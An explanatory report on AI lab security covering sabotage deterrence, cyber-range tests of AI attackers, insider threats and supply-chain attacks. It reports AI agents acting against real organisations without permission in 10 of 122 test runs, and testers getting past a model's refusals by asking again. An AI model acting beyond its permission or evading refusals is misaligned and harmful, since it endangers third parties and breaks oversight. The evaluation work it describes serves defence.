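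A lab can recover from sabotage of a training run much as a grid recovers from a blackout. Labs save copies of a model at intervals during training, so if a lab saves one every three hours and an attacker wipes the machines, it loses at most three hours of training, plus the time for repairs. Subtle corruption takes longer to undo. If an attacker starts tampering with the data on day 20 and the lab notices on day 80, it has to work out when the tampering began, go back to day 20, and repeat 60 days of work.

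A lab has to keep the saved copies of its model weights somewhere the attacker can't reach, as a water company does with its backups. But each extra copy gives attackers another chance to steal the weights, so the lab has to trade recovery from sabotage against protection from theft. A water company can keep as many backups of its pump settings as it likes.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that it is useful for AI projects to be easy to sabotage. They expect that the first state to build AI far more capable than humans could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore try to stop any state from getting there. They could secretly tamper with a training run, attack a data centre's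 computers or power supply, or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every state knows this, each has a reason not to race for dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes states' current position. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate and to build data centres away from cities. The argument's strengths are that it doesn't require rivals to trust each other and that it relies on a weakness today's labs almost certainly have. But supporters of SL5 face an awkward question, because a state might attack a rival's unfinished data centre if it believed it could never sabotage the finished one.

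Critics object that the trigger for a strike is hard to see. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not a better training method, so a state could strike on a false alarm or miss a real advance. They also object that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this kind of deterrence requires a state to strike first, possibly against a nuclear power.

Sabotage may also achieve too little. Iran needed only months to replace the centrifuges it lost to Stuxnet. If saboteurs destroyed two of every ten weeks of a project's work, a 50-week project would take 62.5 weeks, which may not deter a government that expects to gain a decisive advantage. The better labs become at restoring damaged training runs, the weaker the threat of sabotage becomes, and states would have to turn to more violent methods to keep it credible.

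A state that can secretly alter a training run can probably also copy the model, and may prefer to do that instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, so they need labs that can stop attackers at RAND's OC3 level but not at OC5. This becomes harder to maintain as AI gives small groups skills that only states used to have.

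## How far AI attackers get against hardened networks

Researchers can partly measure how much of a state's hacking skill AI now gives small groups. They build a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attackers, then give an AI model a goal and let it work without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release, has built several of these ranges. In April 2026 a model achieved its goal on one of AISI's weakly defended networks for the first time. By November two models could reliably break into a hardened network, whose builders had tried to remove its weaknesses.

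### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit.

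On a range this long, a modest improvement in a model can look like a sudden jump. If the steps were equally hard and independent, raising a model's success rate at each step from 96% to 98% would nearly double its chance of finishing, from about 27% to 52%.

The network was an easy target because nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

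In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through to reach the industrial equipment, so the test showed little about its skill with that equipment. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. It was the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

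Epoch AI explains that Mythos Preview had two versions, and that the one Anthropic gave to the companies in Project Glasswing was much stronger than the early one. The rise from 3 to 6 completions of The Last Ones is weak evidence alone, since two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Better evidence is that the stronger version completed a range that no earlier model had.

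### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its security design. AISI stresses in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that Zero Energy, unlike The Last Ones, has no deliberately planted way in.

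*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separately administered parts: one for the company's offices, one for managing the systems, and one for research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines looks for malicious activity. The models started on a separate computer connected to the network, with no login details. Their goal was to take control of the Windows machines in the research part, and AISI gave them no guidance on how to do it.

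AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time, although AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Its two successors succeeded in every run they finished.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The five months spent building the test don't show how long human attackers would have needed to pass it. Some news coverage compared those months with the five-hour run, but as Thesis9 points out in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), that compares making a test with passing one.

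Besides trying known attacks, the models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, ran experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

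GPT-6.2 Astra beat this network in all twelve runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. The runs are much weaker evidence of what share of hardened networks it could beat, because AISI tested it on only one.

RAND gives its weakest class of attacker, OC1, a budget of up to $1,000, enough for five runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. But AISI had turned off the model's safeguards for its runs, so such an attacker couldn't normally buy the same ones.

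### What the conditions change

The test was run with the model's safeguards off, so it measured what the model could do for someone the safeguards don't restrain. That includes some of the developer's own staff and anyone who steals the weights. A lab whose weights are stolen can therefore no longer control who uses the model to attack others. OpenAI also offers a more permissive version to approved security professionals, whom it monitors.

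Ordinary customers would have a harder time. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A long intrusion needs the model's help repeatedly, and each refusal interrupts the work and may draw attention to the account. The safeguards probably stop most casual misuse, but the tests did not measure how long they would delay a determined attacker.

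Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching the alarms or responding to them. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because the test can't show whether the models would have avoided detection or whether a security team could have removed them in time.

Evading detection may also be the skill that has improved least. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular with OpenAI, the model succeeded in 100% of attempts at simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in only 52% of attempts at evading detection, up from 51%.

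Speed can partly make up for poor hiding. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance of noticing the intruder in any given hour. The chance that it notices nothing during a run is then:

- 1% for GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours
- 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours
- 57% for the fastest run

The 10% figure is invented, and the calculation overstates the faster model's advantage if that model produces the same amount of detectable activity in less time. Even then, defenders have less time to react.

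A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They had no passwords, but they effectively started as intruders with a foothold in the network. The result therefore provides evidence about what happens after a break-in but little about how hard it is to break in.

That is still the relevant question for many organisations. RAND's experts thought even a criminal gang could usually deceive an employee at an average technology company, and CISA tells infrastructure operators to plan for intruders who are already inside. A lab that relies on a strong boundary around its model weights can conclude less from the test, because the mistake left most of the boundary untested.

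AISI had to turn off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects stored passwords, because they worked badly in the simulation. The machines also lacked fixes issued since September 2026. A company with every feature on and every fix installed would have been a harder target, though no one can say how much harder without rerunning the test.

Other conditions made the models' task harder. They had no internet access, whereas a real attacker can look things up and download tools. The company had no employees to deceive, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old systems found in most real networks. Its network was also smaller than most, so the models had less to search but fewer ways in. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the model might improve them.

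The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", and Constantin reports that the agency told them to reassess their resilience now. This seems justified despite the gaps in AISI's test. Few organisations have a network as carefully built as Zero Energy, and the fact that nobody was monitoring the alarms in the test is little reassurance to an organisation that doesn't monitor its own at night.

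### What counts as hardened

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its own safety framework, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support this. OpenAI says a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out a complete new attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Both criteria require hardened targets, but testers use "hardened" to mean quite different things.

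In September, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Two months later, the same model beat Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs.

Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days in widely used products. One was in the part of a common browser that runs websites' code. But Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which is normally on and keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, the model would have needed a second flaw to get out.

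Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", but judging by the browser, it may mean a single product with all its layers of protection working. An attacker has to get through every layer to beat such a product. Inside a company network, an attacker can choose among many machines and services and exploit the trust between them, so a network built from strong products can still be weak. Zero Energy also had some of its layers switched off, so it was hardened by the standards of ordinary companies but probably not by Irregular's.

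The two results are compatible, but Irregular's is hard to use as a forecast. Irregular sorted its challenges by expected difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy ones, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, so the Hard ones were evidently no harder for the model than the Medium ones. No model has solved a challenge in the top group, Elite, but the labels are too unreliable to show how far models are from doing so.

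### Attacks against live defenders

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested AI attackers against defenders that were also AI agents, not people. In each of 20 experiments, a defending agent had 30 minutes to secure a simulated network. An attacking agent then received an entry point and instructions to imitate one of five known state hacking groups, and the two competed for about five and a half hours. The attacker won if it gained administrator rights over the network's accounts or spread to at least three machines.

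Ten experiments used an enterprise network and ten a military one. The table sets them beside AISI's ranges.

| Network | Protection | Who responded | Attacker's start | Attacker's successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | Nobody | Inside | 6 of 10 (May 2026) |
| Zero Energy | Strong, with some features off | Automated software only | Inside, by mistake | 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
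| Enterprise range | Whatever the defender added in 30 minutes | AI agent | A given entry point | 10 of 10 |
| Military range | The same, on a network that takes longer to cross | AI agent | A given entry point | 0 of 10 |

All ten attacks on the military range ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Neither the choice of hacking group nor the choice between two defending models affected who won, so the network itself seems to have determined the outcome.

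An earlier study from the same research group also supports the advice to divide a network into separate parts. Without any defender, an AI attacker needed about four hours to take over an enterprise range completely and about 48 hours to take over a military one. This also raises a doubt about the ten successful defences, because an attacker with five and a half hours might have failed on the military range even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had stopped trying new approaches long before the end and were repeating the same scans. That may be true of the model they used, Claude Opus 4.6, which completed only half of The Last Ones on average. GPT-6.2 Astra, which kept working on Zero Energy for a median of 15 hours, might have found another approach.

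In eight of the ten enterprise experiments, the attackers took over the defender's security software and used it to control the machines it was supposed to protect. Software that can inspect and command every computer in a company is as useful to an intruder as to the security team, so network designers have to protect it at least as well as anything else on the network. A defender who relies on a single such tool can lose both monitoring and control of the network at once.

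The study comes mainly from Alias Robotics, which sells AI for cybersecurity and supplied one of the defending models. Its larger weakness is that it covers only 20 experiments on two networks, so the results may not apply to other networks. Earlier work by the group found that AI defenders reduced attackers' success by 0% to 55%, which suggests that the defenders' value varies a lot between settings.

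### From the network to the plant

An attacker who has crossed a utility's network still needs to know what to do with its machinery. In the past this took engineers who understood the industrial process, and they were scarce. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested whether AI could supply some of their knowledge. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps to particular goals. The models made 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan.

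Three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. The best foreign open-weight model beat those three with 36.2%, while the best American one reached 5.2%. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't check whether the weaker ones lacked the knowledge or refused to help.

None of the models had to carry out its plan or get past defenders, so the study doesn't show that AI can break into a hardened plant. It does show that knowledge of industrial processes is becoming easier to get, and Cooling Tower shows that a model can sometimes carry out an attack on a simulated plant. Frenos used simple supporting software, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better version would have raised the scores.

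A failed attack can also do more harm to an industrial system than to an office network. Old equipment may react badly to unexpected traffic or commands, so an AI agent that is only exploring the network could stop a process by accident. A tester would record that as a failed attack even if it cut off people's water.

### Models without safeguards

Attackers can avoid a company's safeguards by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model's maker can't monitor or ban them, or withdraw the model, and they can often remove its trained refusals. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again.

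In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 (June 2026), matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks that each test one skill. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it.

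AISI has less confidence in the network comparison because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. But the networks are better evidence here, since an intruder has to complete many steps in sequence. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

If the same lag holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, attackers would get an open-weight model that can beat Zero Energy sometime between March and June 2027. This is a rough guess. AISI warned that its measurements can't predict whether open-weight models will also match the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview. If those jumps depended on computing power that the makers of open models don't have, the lag could be much longer.

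Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at one of its ranges cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lowest price, $1,000 buys 840 attempts. That helps a lot if each attempt has a small, independent chance of success, but hardly at all if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models, so for now many of the attempts a persistent attacker makes on a small budget may fail. The attacker could still use the model against 840 different organisations, some of which will have weaknesses it can exploit.

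### The missing test

AI agents under evaluation also reached real companies' systems in 2026, mostly by basic methods. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations without permission in 10 of 122 test runs. Such incidents can't replace a test in which both attacker and defender are prepared.

The most useful test would combine a hardened network, live defenders and an attacker who starts outside, but no public test has done so yet. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start with a foothold inside. If a model succeeds only from inside, a company should spend more on its outer defences. If it succeeds from both starting points, the company has to rely on catching the intruder, and only a test with defenders can show whether the company would succeed.

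The defenders should include people, with AI to help them, and the network should have current security patches and every protection switched on. It also needs simulated staff who log in, forget passwords and install things. Otherwise every odd event would come from the attacker, and the defenders would find it far too easily. For the same reason, some of the defenders' shifts should contain no attack. Since the layout of the network mattered so much in the experiments with AI defenders, the testers would need several networks.

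They would also need many runs. If the defenders won 12 times out of 12, the attacker's true chance of success could still be as high as 22%, which is too high when an attacker can try every week. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%, the defenders would have to win about 300 times in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 300 attacks would cost about $50,000. Staffing the defense would cost more, because 300 runs of 15.4 hours take more than 4,600 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for every seat in the monitoring room.

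## Whether an organisation can rely on its own staff

The simulated company in AISI's hardest test had no employees, so the AI models that attacked it had nobody to bribe or deceive. Real companies have employees, and some become insiders, people who misuse their legitimate access, willingly or under pressure. They may want money, believe in a cause or resent their employer. A foreign state may recruit them, or threaten relatives in their home country until they cooperate. Other people get hired under a false name. Honest employees can also let an attacker in if a caller sounds like their boss.

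### Thefts by people with a pass

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In 2022, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him, he began copying files about the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. In 2023, while still employed by Google, he founded his own AI company in China, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

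Google took about 19 months to notice the uploads. It searched Ding's network history and found them only after learning, at the end of December 2023, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. A colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, so the door records showed him at work.

In January 2026, a jury took three hours to convict former Google engineer Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former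 Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. By comparison, an engineer who stole missile-detection technology got 46 months, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Google, one of the world's most capable technology companies, didn't notice it for a year and a half. A more careful thief might never have been caught.

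A case at OpenAI is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room that had no camera. According to the criminal complaint, described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), cameras elsewhere had filmed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, about six times that month near the room, which he was not authorised to use. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which filmed him going in and checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had used its AI models to help trace the recorder to him. It fired him, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. The company has seen no sign that he took weights, source code or customer data.

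Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the only charge against him, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), but the complaint doesn't allege spying. His lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan stole trade secrets or acted for Saudi Arabia, but they say they are still investigating. In late November the judge granted him $1 million bail, and his trial should start in January, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

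OpenAI believes someone installed the recorder around 28 September, about two days before staff found it. That is far shorter than Google's 19 months, though the public doesn't know whether staff looked behind the television as part of a routine search or by luck.

States have recruited technology workers. In 2019 US prosecutors charged two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with giving Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the government (Justice Department, *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*). A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia soon after Twitter confronted him. Prosecutors said neither man's job required him to see that information, so Twitter could have prevented much of the harm by limiting access.

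### What vetting missed at the CIA

Vetting staff as intelligence agencies do may not be enough to protect AI companies from insiders. The CIA investigates applicants' backgrounds and gives them polygraph tests, but one of its own programmers, Joshua Schulte, leaked hacking tools from the group he worked in. He copied a huge archive of them in April 2016, after a long quarrel with a colleague and his managers, and sent it to WikiLeaks, which began publishing it in March 2017.

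The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks. Investigators then used computer logs to connect the copying to Schulte. A first jury couldn't agree on the main charges, a second convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years for the leak and for possessing images of child abuse.

An internal CIA review found that staff had shared administrator passwords, that the agency had weak controls on removable storage, and that it had not properly separated its most sensitive tools. It also concluded that the agency might still not have known about the theft if the thief had given the archive to a foreign state instead of publishing it. Schulte's quarrel began years after the CIA had cleared him, so a check at hiring could not have detected it.

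### False names and cloned voices

North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities, mainly to earn money for the government. They often rely on helpers in the United States who keep the employers' laptops at home, so that the workers seem to be in the country. One helper, Christina Chapman, got eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Her scheme had placed workers at more than 300 American companies and earned over $17 million.

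In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains other companies' staff to spot deception, hired an impostor who used a stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI. He passed four video interviews, and he passed a background check because the identity belonged to a real American. The company caught him when his new laptop started loading malware, and it says he got no data. A more patient impostor would have done the job well for a year before loading any malware.

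AI helps impostors write applications, get through interviews and do the work. The security company CrowdStrike reported in August 2025 that one North Korean group had got workers into more than 320 companies in twelve months, an increase of 220% on the previous year. The rise may partly reflect better detection. The same month, Anthropic described North Korean workers who held jobs at large companies although they seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without its model. Companies can no longer count on incompetent impostors failing the interview or getting fired.

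AI also makes honest staff easier to fool. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2025 that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. They recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, little better than chance. In an earlier experiment with 101 people, 54% clicked a link in a personalised email written by AI, while 12% clicked one in ordinary junk mail. Emails by human experts did as well as the AI's, but AI could do the experts' work for thousands of targets at little cost.

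In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which all his apparent colleagues were fakes. Training people to spot such fakes will probably become less effective. A rule that staff must call back on a number already on file works however good the fake is, as long as they follow it even when the boss seems to be in a hurry.

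### Fewer people or better people

Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of betraying the organisation in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one betrayal among 1,000 people is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%,

while among 50 people it is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 5%.

In the formula, better vetting can reduce the risk as much as cutting access. If the organisation kept all 1,000 people, it could also get down to 5% by making each of them 20 times less likely to betray it. In practice, it can remove 950 people's access by changing permissions, although their work may suffer. To get the same result through vetting, it would have to identify the rare betrayers in advance.

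Betrayers are so rare that it is very hard to screen them out. A check that caught 80% of each year's betrayers and wrongly flagged only 5% of honest people would be remarkably good. Yet among 1,000 people it would flag about 50 honest ones and, in an average year, fewer than one betrayer. If the organisation removed everyone flagged, it would lose about 5% of its staff and still face about an 18% chance of a betrayal that year.

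The last column of the table gives the chance that two or more people turn against the organisation in the same year. This matters if the organisation requires two people for each sensitive act, such as copying the weights or changing who can access them.

| People with access | Each person's yearly risk | At least one betrayer | At least two betrayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 26% |
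| 1,000 | 0.02%, after the strict check | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.02%, after the strict check | 1% | 0.005% |

A two-person rule cuts the risk by a factor of about 40 in the group of 50, but by less than 2.5 in the group of 1,000, which may well contain a second betrayer. The rule therefore works best after the organisation has reduced the number of people with access. It also helps against deception. A trick that fools half of the people who encounter it will fool both of two people only a quarter of the time, provided they decide separately.

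The 0.1% figure is invented, and a state that knows which 50 people have access will concentrate on them. If that makes each of them five times as likely to betray the organisation, the yearly risk that at least one does rises from 5% to 22%. Even at 5% a year, the risk over ten years is 39%, so a small group still needs monitoring.

The weak point of the two-person figures is their assumption that people act independently. The table overstates the risk by assuming that any two betrayers would find each other and work together, but understates it if one state recruits both or if the second person approves requests without reading them. If a busy colleague approves one request in ten without reading it, an insider who makes ten separate requests has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved, unless somebody investigates the refusals. Shared passwords, like those at the CIA, defeat the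 two-person rule because one person can act as two.

The NSA announced in 2013 that it would start requiring two people for some of its administrators' work, after Edward Snowden, a contractor, had copied a large number of its secret documents. Labs can enforce such a rule in software for a file of model weights, but it wouldn't stop a researcher from passing on what they remember.

### Secrets that people carry home

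Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied this problem for RAND, with help from 20 experts in AI and security. A training method can exist in code, in a design document, in a chat between colleagues and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. Securing one copy does little to protect the others. Many engineers may also need the method for their work. The experts worried most about methods getting out through people, including staff who accidentally reveal something in conversation or in a conference talk.

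Six of the 44 routes on RAND's list are specific to know-how: former employees, coaxing information out of people in conversation, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and corrupting a model's training data so that the model later leaks insights. If the charge against Alfozan is true, his recorder is an example of surveillance inside the building. The experts thought even an amateur could exploit former employees. People who leave a lab still remember what they learned there after it cancels their passwords, and California, where several leading labs are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people joining a competitor.

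Attackers can steal written messages in bulk. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how its AI systems were designed, according to The Cipher Brief. AI tools might also leak secrets within a lab. For example, a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might answer an employee's question with details of a project he isn't supposed to know about.

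RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) use the same numbering as SL1 to SL5. They add to the protection a lab already needs for its weights, and a lab may choose different levels for its weights and its know-how. For example, a lab that thinks attackers mainly want its weights could protect them at level 4 and its know-how at level 2.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | What it requires | Effect on daily work |
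|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Amateurs (ISL1) and lone professionals (ISL2) | Ordinary good practice and, from ISL2, limits on who can see what | Small |
| ISL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme, separated networks, checks on suppliers | Noticeable |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Routine (ISL4) and top-priority (ISL5) state operations | Isolated and shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication | Changes how the whole organisation works |

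The main principle from ISL2 upwards is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part of the secret they need. Fewer people can then betray the whole method, and fewer devices hold it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think labs can probably start on the first three levels now, but may need government help with the top two.

ISL3 is meant to stop insiders, but RAND assumes an insider with few resources. An employee backed by a state is more dangerous, since the state can supply money and equipment and tell the employee exactly what to look for.

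### Objections to strict vetting

A lab that adopted government-style vetting could lose a large part of its research staff to competitors, including some in China. The people a lab most wants can easily work elsewhere, and many would rather not have an investigator question their friends or approve their holiday plans. Such vetting also often requires citizenship, and many of these people come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that, of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

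Suspicion can drive people away even without a formal rule. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage. The department ended it after critics said it treated scientists of Chinese origin as suspects. In one survey of roughly 1,300 such scientists, most said they didn't feel safe as researchers in the United States, and most had thought about leaving.

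Nationality is also a poor test of loyalty. Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi, but Schulte was born in Texas, and Chapman, who helped the North Koreans, is American. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both gave the Soviet Union secrets from the wartime atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Fuchs was born in Germany and Hall in New York. A ban on foreigners would not have kept Hall out, and the laboratory would have lost several of its best physicists along with Fuchs.

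Defenders of vetting reply that some governments can put pressure on people through relatives in their home country, and that a lab which ignores this leaves its staff exposed. That is fair, but it supports helping employees at least as much as excluding them. Employees have more reason to report a threat if they do not expect to lose their jobs or be treated as suspects.

The complaint that security slows research is harder to answer. New training methods often improve because many people try them and compare results, which compartments prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for know-how than for weights, because protecting ideas means restricting conversations as well as access to computers. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion among the scientists, against the army's wishes. They had the bomb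 ready in 1945, but the Soviet Union also obtained the design.

Very few people need to be able to copy a model's weights. A lab could apply strict vetting and the two-person rule to those 50 or so people, who would know what they were agreeing to, and let everyone else use the model without being able to copy the weights. There is no such easy compromise for know-how, so a lab probably has to choose a few methods to protect strictly and accept that competitors will learn the rest.

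### Testing the staff

Prosecutions can't show how well labs manage this risk, because they involve only insiders who were caught. Labs could measure it more directly by counting how many people can copy the model weights on their own, which should be none, and how many know each important method in full. They could also have trusted employees attempt thefts without warning the security team, send in applicants with false documents, and have testers phone the help desk using a clone of an executive's voice.

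The time to detection matters as much as the number of successes, since a lab that notices a theft after 19 months is too late to stop it. Twenty staged thefts wouldn't be enough, because even if the lab caught them all, the true chance of missing one could still be as high as 14%. Some testers would also need to know the lab's monitoring well, as Schulte knew the CIA's systems, because a real insider has had months to learn what sets off the alarms.

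## Whether an organisation can rely on its suppliers

An organisation can limit what its own staff can reach and test them with fake phone calls, but it has far less control over the people who write, host and manufacture the software and hardware it uses. A program usually runs with the same rights as the person who installed it, and most programs include other people's code, which in turn includes code from others. A developer who installs one library may be running code by dozens of authors he has never heard of.

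Some of the weaknesses an organisation inherits from its suppliers are accidental. In October 2026 researchers using an OpenAI model found serious flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites. Governments and companies took their sites offline while they installed a fix, as Wright reports in *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (2026).

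In a supply-chain attack, someone deliberately uses a supplier to reach its customers. There are four main routes:

- Tampered updates: the attacker breaks into a software maker and alters its product before the maker ships it.
- Captured open-source projects: the attacker steals a maintainer's account, or becomes a maintainer.
- Connected business services: the attacker breaks into a service, such as one for sales or payroll, that has permission to read the customer's data.
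- Hardware: the attacker alters a chip or device in the factory or on its way to the customer.

Customers usually check an update by its digital signature, which proves that it came from the supplier and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. This check cannot detect tampering that happened before the supplier signed the update.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a network-monitoring program called Orion to about 33,000 customers. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service were inside SolarWinds by September 2019. That autumn they practised by slipping harmless code into a release. Then they took over the server that turns Orion's source code into the finished product. They made it swap in a malicious file during each build and restore the original afterwards, so developers who read the source code saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds digitally signed the infected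 program and began shipping it in March 2020.

As many as 18,000 SolarWinds customers followed security advice and installed a software update that contained the attackers' hidden code. The code stayed inactive for about two weeks on each network, then contacted the attackers, who chose which victims to pursue. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the attackers exploited further, or about 0.6% of those exposed.

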